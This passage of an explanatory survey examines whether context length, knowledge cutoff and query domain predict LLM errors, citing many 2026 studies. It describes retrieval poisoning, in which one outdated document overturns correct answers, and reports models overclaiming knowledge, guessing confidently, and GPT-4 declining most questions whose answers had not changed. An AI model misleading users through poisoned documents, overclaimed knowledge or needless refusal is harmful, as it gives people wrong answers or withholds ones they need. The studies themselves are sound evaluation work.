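*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested models on documents generated from a database of invented facts, so that a program could score every answer. This is a more realistic test than padding prompts with spaces, which companies rarely do. Of the 35 open-weight models in the study, 26 ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Accuracy fell for 25 of the 26 models. The median change was a 10.4-point drop, and the losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, from 24.8% to 28.6%, but its accuracy was poor at both lengths.

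Roig measured fabrication by asking questions the documents couldn't answer, such as questions about people they didn't mention. The share of these questions that received invented answers rose in 19 of the 26 models. The rise was small for the median model, from about 27.5% to 30.6%, but large for some of the better ones, such as GLM 4.5 Air, which went from 3.4% to 12.4%.

Eleven models also ran at 200,000 tokens, and all of them had fabrication rates of at least 10%. GLM 4.6's accuracy fell from 93.3% at 32,000 tokens to 85.8% at 128,000 and 37.7% at 200,000. Extrapolating linearly from the first two results would have given about 80% for the third. At 200,000 tokens, the model also invented answers to 71.6% of the unanswerable questions.

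Longer prompts also contained more documents, so length alone doesn't explain these falls. Some questions asked for a count or a sum across all the documents, which takes more work when there are more of them. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93.1% to 60.7% on these questions, but only from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document. More documents probably also contain more near-matches that a model can wrongly use as an answer when the documents don't contain one.

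### Padding up to 790,000 tokens

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The researchers were studying how agents rewrite their own notes, and wanted to rule out long prompts as the cause of a decline. They gave models 50 visual-pattern puzzles and padded the prompt with other puzzles that had no solutions. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% at about 99,000 tokens to 42.0% at about 790,000, a change that was not statistically significant over ten runs.

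The result is compatible with a modest real decline. Based on the spread of the runs, the 95% interval for the change is from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1. GPT-5.4 lost 3.6 points in the same test. When the padding puzzles came with solutions, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each lost about 2 points between roughly 250,000 and 733,000 tokens. All five changes were losses, which would be slightly surprising if length had no effect.

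A bigger limitation is that the shortest prompt in the padding test was already 99,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% at that length, but 38.6% elsewhere in the paper on the same kind of puzzle with no stored notes in the prompt. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at the shortest length tested.

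These results don't really conflict with Roig's. Roig's questions required models to find facts scattered through the prompt or establish that a fact was missing, whereas a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can ignore the rest of the prompt. The models differ too, since all of Roig's were open-weight and several were small.

Other work suggests that the effect of context length depends on the task, even for the same model. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens and averaged each model's scores over the range, with more weight on the longer intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 when the range stopped at 128,000 tokens to 49.7 when it extended to 1 million. Over the full range, the model still scored 98.3 at learning to classify from examples in the prompt.

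Huang and colleagues found that when they extended the range of input lengths, the overall score fell by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off. The second figure overstates the effect of length because the test software cut out the middle of any prompt that exceeded a model's window. GLM-4.7's window is about 200,000 tokens, so it never received much of the longest inputs.

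The results from late 2026 are similarly mixed. In October, Tran and Saparov compared prompts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per length, the test could easily have missed a real fall of 10 points. *LEAPS* (2026), from the same month, tested prompts only up to 128,000 tokens. As prompts grew, recall stayed fairly steady, the ability to track changing facts declined smoothly, and pattern learning improved at first because longer prompts contained more examples.

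Newer models can still lose accuracy at modest context lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options. Its accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. The two sets of inputs used different documents and questions, so length may not explain the whole drop.

### Failure at a fixed share of the window

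If models failed at a predictable fraction of their context window, context length would help predict which outputs to trust. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) place the failure point for Qwen2.5-7B at 40–50% of its 128,000-token window, where the model's score for overlap with the reference answers fell from about 0.56 to 0.30.

The evidence for that threshold is weak. Wang and colleagues left every text at its natural length to avoid padding, so the texts and questions changed along with the length. The short items came from one reading test and the long ones from another. The researchers also restricted four of their five methods for locating the threshold to peaks between 30% and 60% of the context window, so those methods could hardly have placed it outside that range.

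Other tests of the same model don't show a common breaking point. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. On NoLiMa, where the question shares few words with the passage it needs, accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, a quarter of the model's context window. On a test that requires finding several values planted in the text, accuracy fell only from 85.0% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 64,000, about half the window.

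The fraction of the window at which accuracy drops varies even more between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21 points on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of essays, less than 6% of its window. GLM 4.7 lost only 3 points in Roig's test at 128,000 tokens, roughly 64% of its window, but collapsed at 200,000.

### Long searches

An agent that searches the web fills its own context with pages and reasoning, so a long context is often a sign that the search is going badly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) tested four open-weight models on three search benchmarks. Accuracy dropped sharply as the context grew. Long before the window was full, the models tended to give up or to give a wrong answer while expressing doubt. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways.

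Difficult questions produce longer searches, which could explain the pattern even if length itself has no effect. Xia and colleagues partly checked this by having a second model label each step as progress or struggle. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps ended badly more often. Among runs with a similar share of struggling steps, the longer ones generally did worse. Length and struggle both seem to contribute, but struggle isn't metadata because labeling it requires reading the steps.

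GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0% when it shortened its context by summarising its work each time the context reached 32,000 tokens. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain probably came from searching for longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), however, reports that compressing the context made agents decline faster, and that the number of steps predicted failure better than the number of tokens.

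### What a token count supports

Without measurements of the model and task in question, a high token count is a weak reason to distrust an output, and a low one is no reason to trust it. In Roig's test, DeepSeek V3.1 got 9.6% of its answers wrong at 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.3 70B got 33.4% wrong at 32,000. A company that checked the answers to the longest prompts first would have started with DeepSeek's, which were wrong less often.

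Even for one model, how well context length predicts errors depends on how long the prompts are. Suppose half of a company's prompts have 32,000 tokens and half have 128,000. If DeepSeek V3.1 makes errors at the rates Roig measured, length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.60. For GLM 4.6, with prompts split evenly between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the AUROC is about 0.75.

A context-length cut-off for trusting outputs has to come from testing the model on the work it will do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the longest context at which a model still meets a set level of reliability on a defined workload. It recommends giving the model the same task at every length, so that difficulty doesn't change along with length, and running the task several times at each one.

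*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models at several context lengths on a task that involved tracking a variable through six steps, with 30 trials at each length. Qwen3-8B's accuracy had declined by the time the context reached 16,000 tokens, while the 14B and 32B versions were still correct at 28,000, the longest length tested. With only 30 trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

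The cut-off also depends on what error rate the company will tolerate. DeepSeek V3.1 got 4.5% of Roig's questions wrong at 32,000 tokens, so a company that tolerates 5% would need a limit between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Roig didn't test any lengths in between, so the company would have to find that limit itself or stop at 32,000.

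## Staleness of knowledge

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Staleness is the risk that a fact the model learned before that date has since changed. An error predictor can estimate this risk without reading the answer, because logs record when someone asked a question and many companies publish their models' cutoffs.

### Three ways to be out of date

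The simplest case is an event after the model's training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in 2023 can't know who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 1,802 events from after their cutoffs. With no document to read, the models answered 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions correctly.

A model can also learn a fact correctly and then miss a later change. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B, whose training data ends in September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, the governor at the cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro.

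Finally, a model may give the old value of a fact that changed before the cutoff. The same model named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, although Sharp had already bought it. The old value probably appears more often in the training data than the new one, so this error is similar to errors on rarely mentioned facts.

Comparing the question's date with the cutoff can't catch the Dynabook error, and such errors can be more common than errors about facts from after the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues asked six small models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. Gemma-2-9B, with a cutoff of June 2024, named the wrong past holder on 545 questions whose right answer predated its cutoff and on 127 whose right answer came later. Llama-2-7B, with a cutoff 21 months earlier,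 did so on 130 questions from before its cutoff and 355 from after it.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

A company's published cutoff describes the data it collected, but the model may have learned little from the most recent part. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate the cutoff from the questions a model can answer. They extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the reported event. Each model is asked all of them and may say "I don't know". A second model then scores each response from 0 to 2 against a reference answer.

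An algorithm then puts the scores in date order and looks for sudden drops. It splits the timeline wherever using a separate average for each side improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding a split. The table compares the resulting dates with the cutoff the company states and the one the model gives when asked.

| Model | Stated by the company | Reported by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
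| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have gone through two phases of training, with less recent data in the later one. That may be right for some models, but at least 11 models from nine companies have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. A shared cause, such as a common source of web data or a change in the difficulty of the questions, seems more likely than nine companies ending a training phase in the same week.

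Models also differ in how they handle questions about events after their cutoff. After its last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and got most of the others wrong. A date past the cutoff therefore predicts a missing answer from Gemini and a wrong one from GPT-OSS-120B.

Even a measured cutoff applies only to the kind of fact used to measure it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated US financial facts, such as monthly inflation and month-end share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, more than a year and a half before the first of the two drops that Pęzik and colleagues found with news questions. GPT-5's financial knowledge, by contrast, ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff.

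### Age and volatility

The time since the cutoff matters only in combination with volatility, which is how often a kind of fact changes. Suppose that a kind of fact changes at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that it still holds *t* years after the model learned it is

P(still true) = exp(−*rt*)

If an office changes hands every four years on average, *r* is 0.25, and the chance that the same person still holds it after 18 months is exp(−0.375), or about 69%. For a birthplace, *r* is practically zero, so the chance stays near 100% however old the model is.

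An error in the cutoff causes an equal error in *t*. If someone asks GPT-OSS-120B about such an office in January 2026, 18 months have passed since its stated cutoff but 28 since its measured one, which lowers the chance that the office has not changed hands from 69% to 56%. The formula also assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, which is wrong for fixed terms. If every holder serves exactly four years, the chance of no change in a randomly chosen 18-month period is 62.5%, but anyone who knows the date of the next handover can make a much better prediction.

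When one model answers all of a company's questions in the same week, *t* is the same for every question. Age alone then has an AUROC of 0.5, so only *r* can help rank the answers.

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) tested this combination of age and volatility on 322 questions from real web searches. The answers to 48% of them had changed between 2018 and 2021. T5, a small language model with knowledge from 2018, scored 36.0% accuracy on the 2018 answers and 17.4% on the 2021 answers. Zhang and Choi trained a second model to predict how long a fact will last, then multiplied T5's confidence in each answer by the predicted chance that the fact still held three years later.

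For comparison, they lowered T5's confidence by the same amount on every question, keeping the total reduction equal. This uniform cut, which accounts for the model's age but not for which facts are volatile, reduced the calibration error from 0.265 to 0.180, while adjusting each question for the volatility of its fact reduced it to 0.131.

However, the ranking of the answers hardly changed. T5's AUROC was 0.766 before any adjustment and 0.765 after the per-question adjustment. The AUROC of DPR, a system that looked up its answers in the 2018 Wikipedia, rose only from 0.629 to 0.654. This may be partly because the duration estimates were rough. More than 60% fell within three years of the truth, but the average error was over eight years. The duration model also read T5's answer along with the question, so it was not strictly a metadata predictor.

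A model can also err by treating every fact as likely to change. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the same questions, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not.

Volatility alone is a weak feature too, at least on standard benchmarks. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label questions as evergreen or mutable, and tested whether the label predicted Llama-3.1-8B's errors on six sets of questions. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. Llama did better on evergreen questions, answering 39.9% correctly against 34.4% of mutable ones in one set of search queries, but only 18% of that set was mutable. With those proportions, a two-way label can't get an AUROC above about 0.52.

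The label probably works better than the benchmarks suggest, for two reasons. First, the benchmarks' reference answers are old, so a model can get full marks for an outdated answer. One answer key still lists 18 teams in the Greek football league, which had 14 by 2025. Second, mutable questions are rarer in the benchmarks than in at least one sample of real use. Pletenev and colleagues built a dataset from queries to an AI chat assistant, and most of those queries were mutable.

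A question can be volatile even if its wording doesn't mention time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention. The model applied older US thresholds without expressing doubt, although that level had become the EU's limit in February 2024. To label such a question as volatile, a labeller has to know that exposure limits change.

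### Laws amended after the cutoff

Law is a useful test for stale knowledge because every change has an official date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German statutes that changed after November 2024, later than the cutoffs of the two models they tested. In one question, a tenant uses email in February 2025 to object to an eviction. The objection is valid, but before January 2025 the law required a signed letter.

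They tested each model on its own, with web search and with a curated corpus of statutes. For the corpus, a program read the date of the events from the question and retrieved only versions of the law in force on that date. A judge model then scored every answer on several criteria. The table shows the share of answers with a perfect score on three of them. (The corpus had two search methods with similar results, and these figures are for the one based on similarity of meaning.)

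| Model and setting | Right outcome | Right reasoning | Right version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 alone | 40.0% | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 with web search | 47.0% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 with the corpus | 83.5% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 24.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with web search | 63.5% | 17.4% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the corpus | 87.0% | 51.3% | 70.4% |

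Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of those right. Both models did worse than that on their own, as one would expect of a model that confidently applies a repealed rule. The prompt told them to say when they had too little information, but Claude did so only 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

Prior and colleagues kept only questions whose answer depends on an amendment. Most provisions stay the same from one year to the next, so these figures are not error rates for legal questions in general. The 60% rate of wrong outcomes for ChatGPT-5.1 alone applies only when the relevant law has changed, and the chance of that depends on the law's volatility.

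The effect of web search differed so much between the two models that knowing only that a search tool ran would help little in deciding whether to trust the answer. Search can also favour current law when a question is about past events. Prior and colleagues wrote another 113 questions about events that fell under an earlier version of a law. ChatGPT-5.2 got 56 outcomes right on its own and 53 with web search. Across these questions and a harder set involving several provisions, answers based on web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for older ones. A predictor of legal errors therefore needs the date of the events as well as the date of the question.

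### Detecting outdated facts from activations

A model's activations might show that a fact is out of date even when its answer doesn't. Elbadry and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to detect whether the right answer to a question had changed since the model's cutoff. The probes had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on facts left out of their training, across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

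Those scores were inflated. Each question named a year, and an answer could have changed since the cutoff only if that year was after the cutoff. A probe could therefore do well by detecting "2025" in the prompt, which anyone can read without access to the model. When Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probes only on questions about years after the cutoff, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. The best-performing layer also changed in five of the six models, so researchers relying on the uncontrolled test would have chosen the wrong layer in those models.

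On the same controlled test, existing methods that rely on a model's uncertainty or on signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Answer length, a piece of metadata, scored 0.54. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind cannot, by construction, detect outdated facts, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The models' average entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 1.12 for right answers to unchanged questions, 1.99 for outdated names and 2.93 for invented ones, so uncertainty does carry some information. But in their example of a filter based on entropy, 55% of the outdated names were still accepted.

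What the probes detect is less clear, since a model can't have stored a change that happened after its training. Elbadry and colleagues link the signal to competition between the different holders that the model associates with a position. If they are right, the probes may be detecting something close to volatility. The probes' scores depend on the model as well as the question. When a fact had changed between two models' cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. The study has no baseline that uses only the type of position and the time since the cutoff, so it doesn't show how much of the result the simple formula could have matched.

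### Whether models know their own knowledge period

Asking a model what it knows would be easier than measuring its cutoff. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 financial facts from 1999 to 2026. The model first had to choose the right value from a few options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission of not knowing it. To measure knowledge, the researchers counted only 1,340 facts, excluding those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would get about 27% of the 1,340 right.

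GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it disclaimed. It identified the end of its knowledge period well, disclaiming nearly all facts from after the third quarter of 2024. It also disclaimed 46% of the facts from within that period, yet got 75% of those right.

The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time and claimed knowledge 5% of the time. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since picking a share price from four options is easier than producing one.

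Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite fault. It claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. A user who relied on these claims would have been most misled about events from 2022. The length of such gaps depends on the threshold chosen. A different threshold widens GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, though Llama's stays at six or seven.

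The date of a fact predicts GPT-5's errors about as well as the model's self-reported knowledge of that fact. Splitting the answers by date at GPT-5's measured knowledge cutoff gives an AUROC of roughly 0.7, as does splitting them by self-reported knowledge. The comparison is slightly biased towards the date because Qian and colleagues used the same answers to locate the cutoff.

### When the retrieved document is out of date

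The usual remedy for staleness is to retrieve a document and have the model answer from it. This can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the document is older than the model's knowledge. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to government agencies. They took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and added one document stating the old position.

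When the prompt did not tell the models to trust the document, it overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, on about 50 questions each. When the prompt told them to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that the model had got right without it.

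Models followed current documents even more often, in 97% to 100% of trials. Whether retrieval helps therefore depends on how many of the documents are out of date. Suppose that a model gets 90% of questions right from memory, that a current document raises this to 98%, and that an outdated one makes the model change 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, leaving 63%. Retrieval then lowers accuracy if more than about 23% of the documents are outdated. Under the same assumptions, the threshold is about 68% for a model that gets only 60% right from memory. These figures are invented, but they show why an archive could make a newer model less accurate even if it helped an older one that knew less.

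A model is even less able to detect errors in a document about events after its cutoff, because its training data contains nothing that could contradict the text. Lai and Huang gave models passages with a planted false answer, which is a harsher test than an outdated document. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the false answer for 34% of events before its cutoff and 81% of events after it.

Models make little use of a document's date, the most obvious metadata for judging whether its content is stale. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document with a question dated either when the document was still valid or after it no longer was. Changing the date had only a small effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47, while smaller models improved less.

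A retrieval system can instead use dates to rank newer documents higher before the model sees them. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. A publication date is also an imperfect guide to whether a page is still correct, since a page about someone's birthplace is still right after ten years, while one about a software interface may be wrong after a month.

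## Query domain

A question's domain is its field, such as law, medicine or software engineering. This label is usually derived from the query's text, although some routers sort queries by their source instead.

### One question, many classes

A question about a German tenancy rule amended in 2026 can be classified as a question about law, about German law or about a recent amendment. A model may have a different error rate for each class, and nothing in the question determines which rate applies. This is the reference-class problem, which Hájek (2007) describes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* as arising when something can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

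Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of cases. Hájek argues that other interpretations face versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) similarly argues that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief must still decide which objective considerations should shape it.

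Narrow classes fit a question better but contain fewer past cases. Suppose that a company has checked 1,000 of a model's legal answers.

| Class | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 18–23% |
| German law | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21–40% |
| German rules amended in 2026 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7–93% |

According to a University of Kent blog post, Cheng suggested to lawyers in 2009 that they choose between classes with Akaike's information criterion. Under this criterion, a finer division scores better for fitting past data more closely and worse for each extra rate that must be estimated. Splitting one class into two is worthwhile if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 1. In the example, separating German law from other law raises it by 3.2. Separating the amended rules from the rest of German law raises it by only 0.4,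 so the company would keep German law as one class and predict a 30% chance of error for the tenancy question.

That estimate is probably too low. Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 without search on German rules that had changed after its cutoff, and it got 60% of the outcomes wrong. We can't learn this from four past cases, but we can infer it if we know why models fail on amended laws. The criterion selects the class that the data can support, but the relevant class may be narrower.

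Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, are more optimistic about systems that make many predictions. They accept that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem for a single case, but argue that such tools can efficiently reduce it at scale. Scale might help because conflicting predictions about many questions can be tested against the number of errors, while a single question allows no such test. If one predictor gives a thousand questions a 30% chance of error because of their jurisdiction, and another gives the same questions 10% because of their topic, the company can count the wrong answers, and at least one predictor will have to change.

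### Model rankings by field

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, compared the factual knowledge of 36 models on 6,000 questions. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models had no tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

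The score penalises wrong guesses:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When the benchmark came out, only three models scored above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but guessed less, and had the highest score, 4.8.

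The models' ranking varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in the other two domains. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

This is a good reason to choose a model by field, but it gives little guidance on which fields to distrust. Jackson and colleagues show each model's domain score relative to other models in the same domain, so a reader can see which model is best at law but not whether legal answers are riskier than medical ones. The score also isn't an error rate, since a model that scores zero may have got half its answers wrong or answered nothing.

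Small classes are a problem here too. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the questions and warn that domain results on this subset are unreliable. That is an average of about 14 questions for each of the 42 topics. If a model gets 40% of 14 questions right, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points either way.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 43 on the original questions. In October the company moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when the new version launched (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon has since overtaken it with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. Even the most accurate model on that page, Claude Fable 5.1, answers only 68% of the questions correctly.

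### Invented references in four fields

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared how often language models invent references in four fields. Naser asked ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, for references on about 25 topics in each field. The models had no web access. A program then looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and counted a reference as invented unless it closely matched a record in one of them. The last two columns of the table apply Naser's rates to 1,000 references per field.

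| Field | Share invented | Invented per 1,000 | Real per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing (NLP) and AI | 26.6% | 266 | 734 |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% | 394 | 606 |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% | 418 | 582 |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% | 501 | 499 |

The differences between the four fields are highly significant, but the field accounts for only 3.7% of the variation in whether a reference is real. That percentage is the square of Cramér's V (0.193), a measure of association that doesn't grow with the sample. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what equal rates would produce, grows in proportion to the number of references. It is 2,603.5 here, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 7.8. The same four rates in a sample of 1,000 would give about 37. The 2,603.5 is also too high because the test treats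 the references as independent, though many came from the same prompts.

An error predictor that knows only the field therefore does badly on individual references. With 1,000 references per field, there are 1,579 invented and 2,421 real ones, which makes 3,822,759 pairs of one invented and one real reference. The predictor ranks a pair correctly when the invented reference comes from the field with the higher rate:

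501 × (734 + 606 + 582) + 418 × (734 + 606) + 394 × 734 = 1,812,238

It ties when both references come from the same field:

266 × 734 + 394 × 606 + 418 × 582 + 501 × 499 = 927,283

Counting each tie as half gives

AUROC = (1,812,238 + ½ × 927,283) / 3,822,759 ≈ 0.60

The AUROC is still only 0.63 among pairs from different fields, so ties aren't the main reason for the low figure. A librarian who checked only the structural engineering references would check a quarter of the total and find 32% of the invented ones, compared with 25% for a random quarter. If the librarian instead accepted only the NLP and AI references without checking, 266 of every 1,000 references accepted this way would be invented.

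The model's name is a slightly better predictor. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same calculation on Naser's counts for the ten models gives an AUROC of 0.63. Naser's content-based classifier, trained on the text of the references, reached 0.876.

The audit probably overstates how often models invent references. Of those it counted as invented, 58% were near matches that just missed the threshold. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and 71 turned out to be real. Counting all the near matches as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Naser doesn't report how this changes the rate in each field. If every field's rate fell by the same factor, the AUROC would drop to about 0.57.

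### From a field's error rate to a single answer

Someone who decides how far to trust an answer because of its domain is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. In the past, the model got 20% of its legal answers wrong.
2. The new question comes from the same mix of legal questions.
3. The same model will answer it, with the same settings and tools.

The conclusion is that the new answer has a 20% chance of being wrong.

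The first premise depends on how errors are counted, which can matter a great deal, as the near matches in Naser's audit show.

The third fails whenever a company changes models, and the new error rate can be higher or lower. In Naser's audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its references and its successor, GPT-5-mini, invented 11.4%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku rose from 48.8% in version 3.5 to 56.8% in version 4.5. Sometimes the error rate barely changes. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also more likely to answer when it didn't know. By those figures, about a quarter of each model's answers were wrong.

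The model can also change within a single product. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 handed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that most such handovers on Artificial Analysis's broader index were on science questions. The domain of a question can therefore affect which model answers it, and an error rate for "Fable 5 on science" may combine the errors of two models. A company that logs which model answered can detect the change and test again.

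The second premise is the one that usually fails, because the label can stay the same while the questions change. Naser asked for "recent" papers in some prompts and for the most influential papers on the topic in others. The models invented 74.1% of the references when asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for influential ones, and all ten did worse on recent papers. Both figures are higher than the rate for any of the four fields, probably because the field rates also include prompts in which the model only had to choose from a list of papers. An engineer who asks a model to recall recent papers should probably expect a higher rate of invented references than the 50.1% for structural engineering, at least by Naser's strict count.

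The kind of question can matter as much as the field. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra answered 78% and 50%. A predictor that used only the question type would have an AUROC of 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and 0.65 for Astra. Both are slightly higher than the AUROC from using the four fields in Naser's audit, but the two tests are too different for a close comparison.

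Suppose Astra's error rates, 22% on reasoning questions and 50% on the rest, held for a company's own questions. The model would get about 28% wrong if 80% of the questions were reasoning questions, and about 44% wrong if only 20% were, with no change in either rate. A company that knows both rates can recalculate the average when the mix changes, but it can't detect that change from a log that records only subjects such as "law" or "health".

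Benchmarks make this worse because their designers choose questions that are useful for testing. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from several companies and used the results to make the final set hard enough. The error rate on those questions therefore probably overstates the error rate on everyday ones. Version 1.1 changed the mix of questions again, and models scored 2 points lower on average, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of questions that had become too easy.

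Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion applies the same 20% figure to every legal answer. That is enough to estimate how many errors a batch of legal answers contains, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

### Domain as a stand-in

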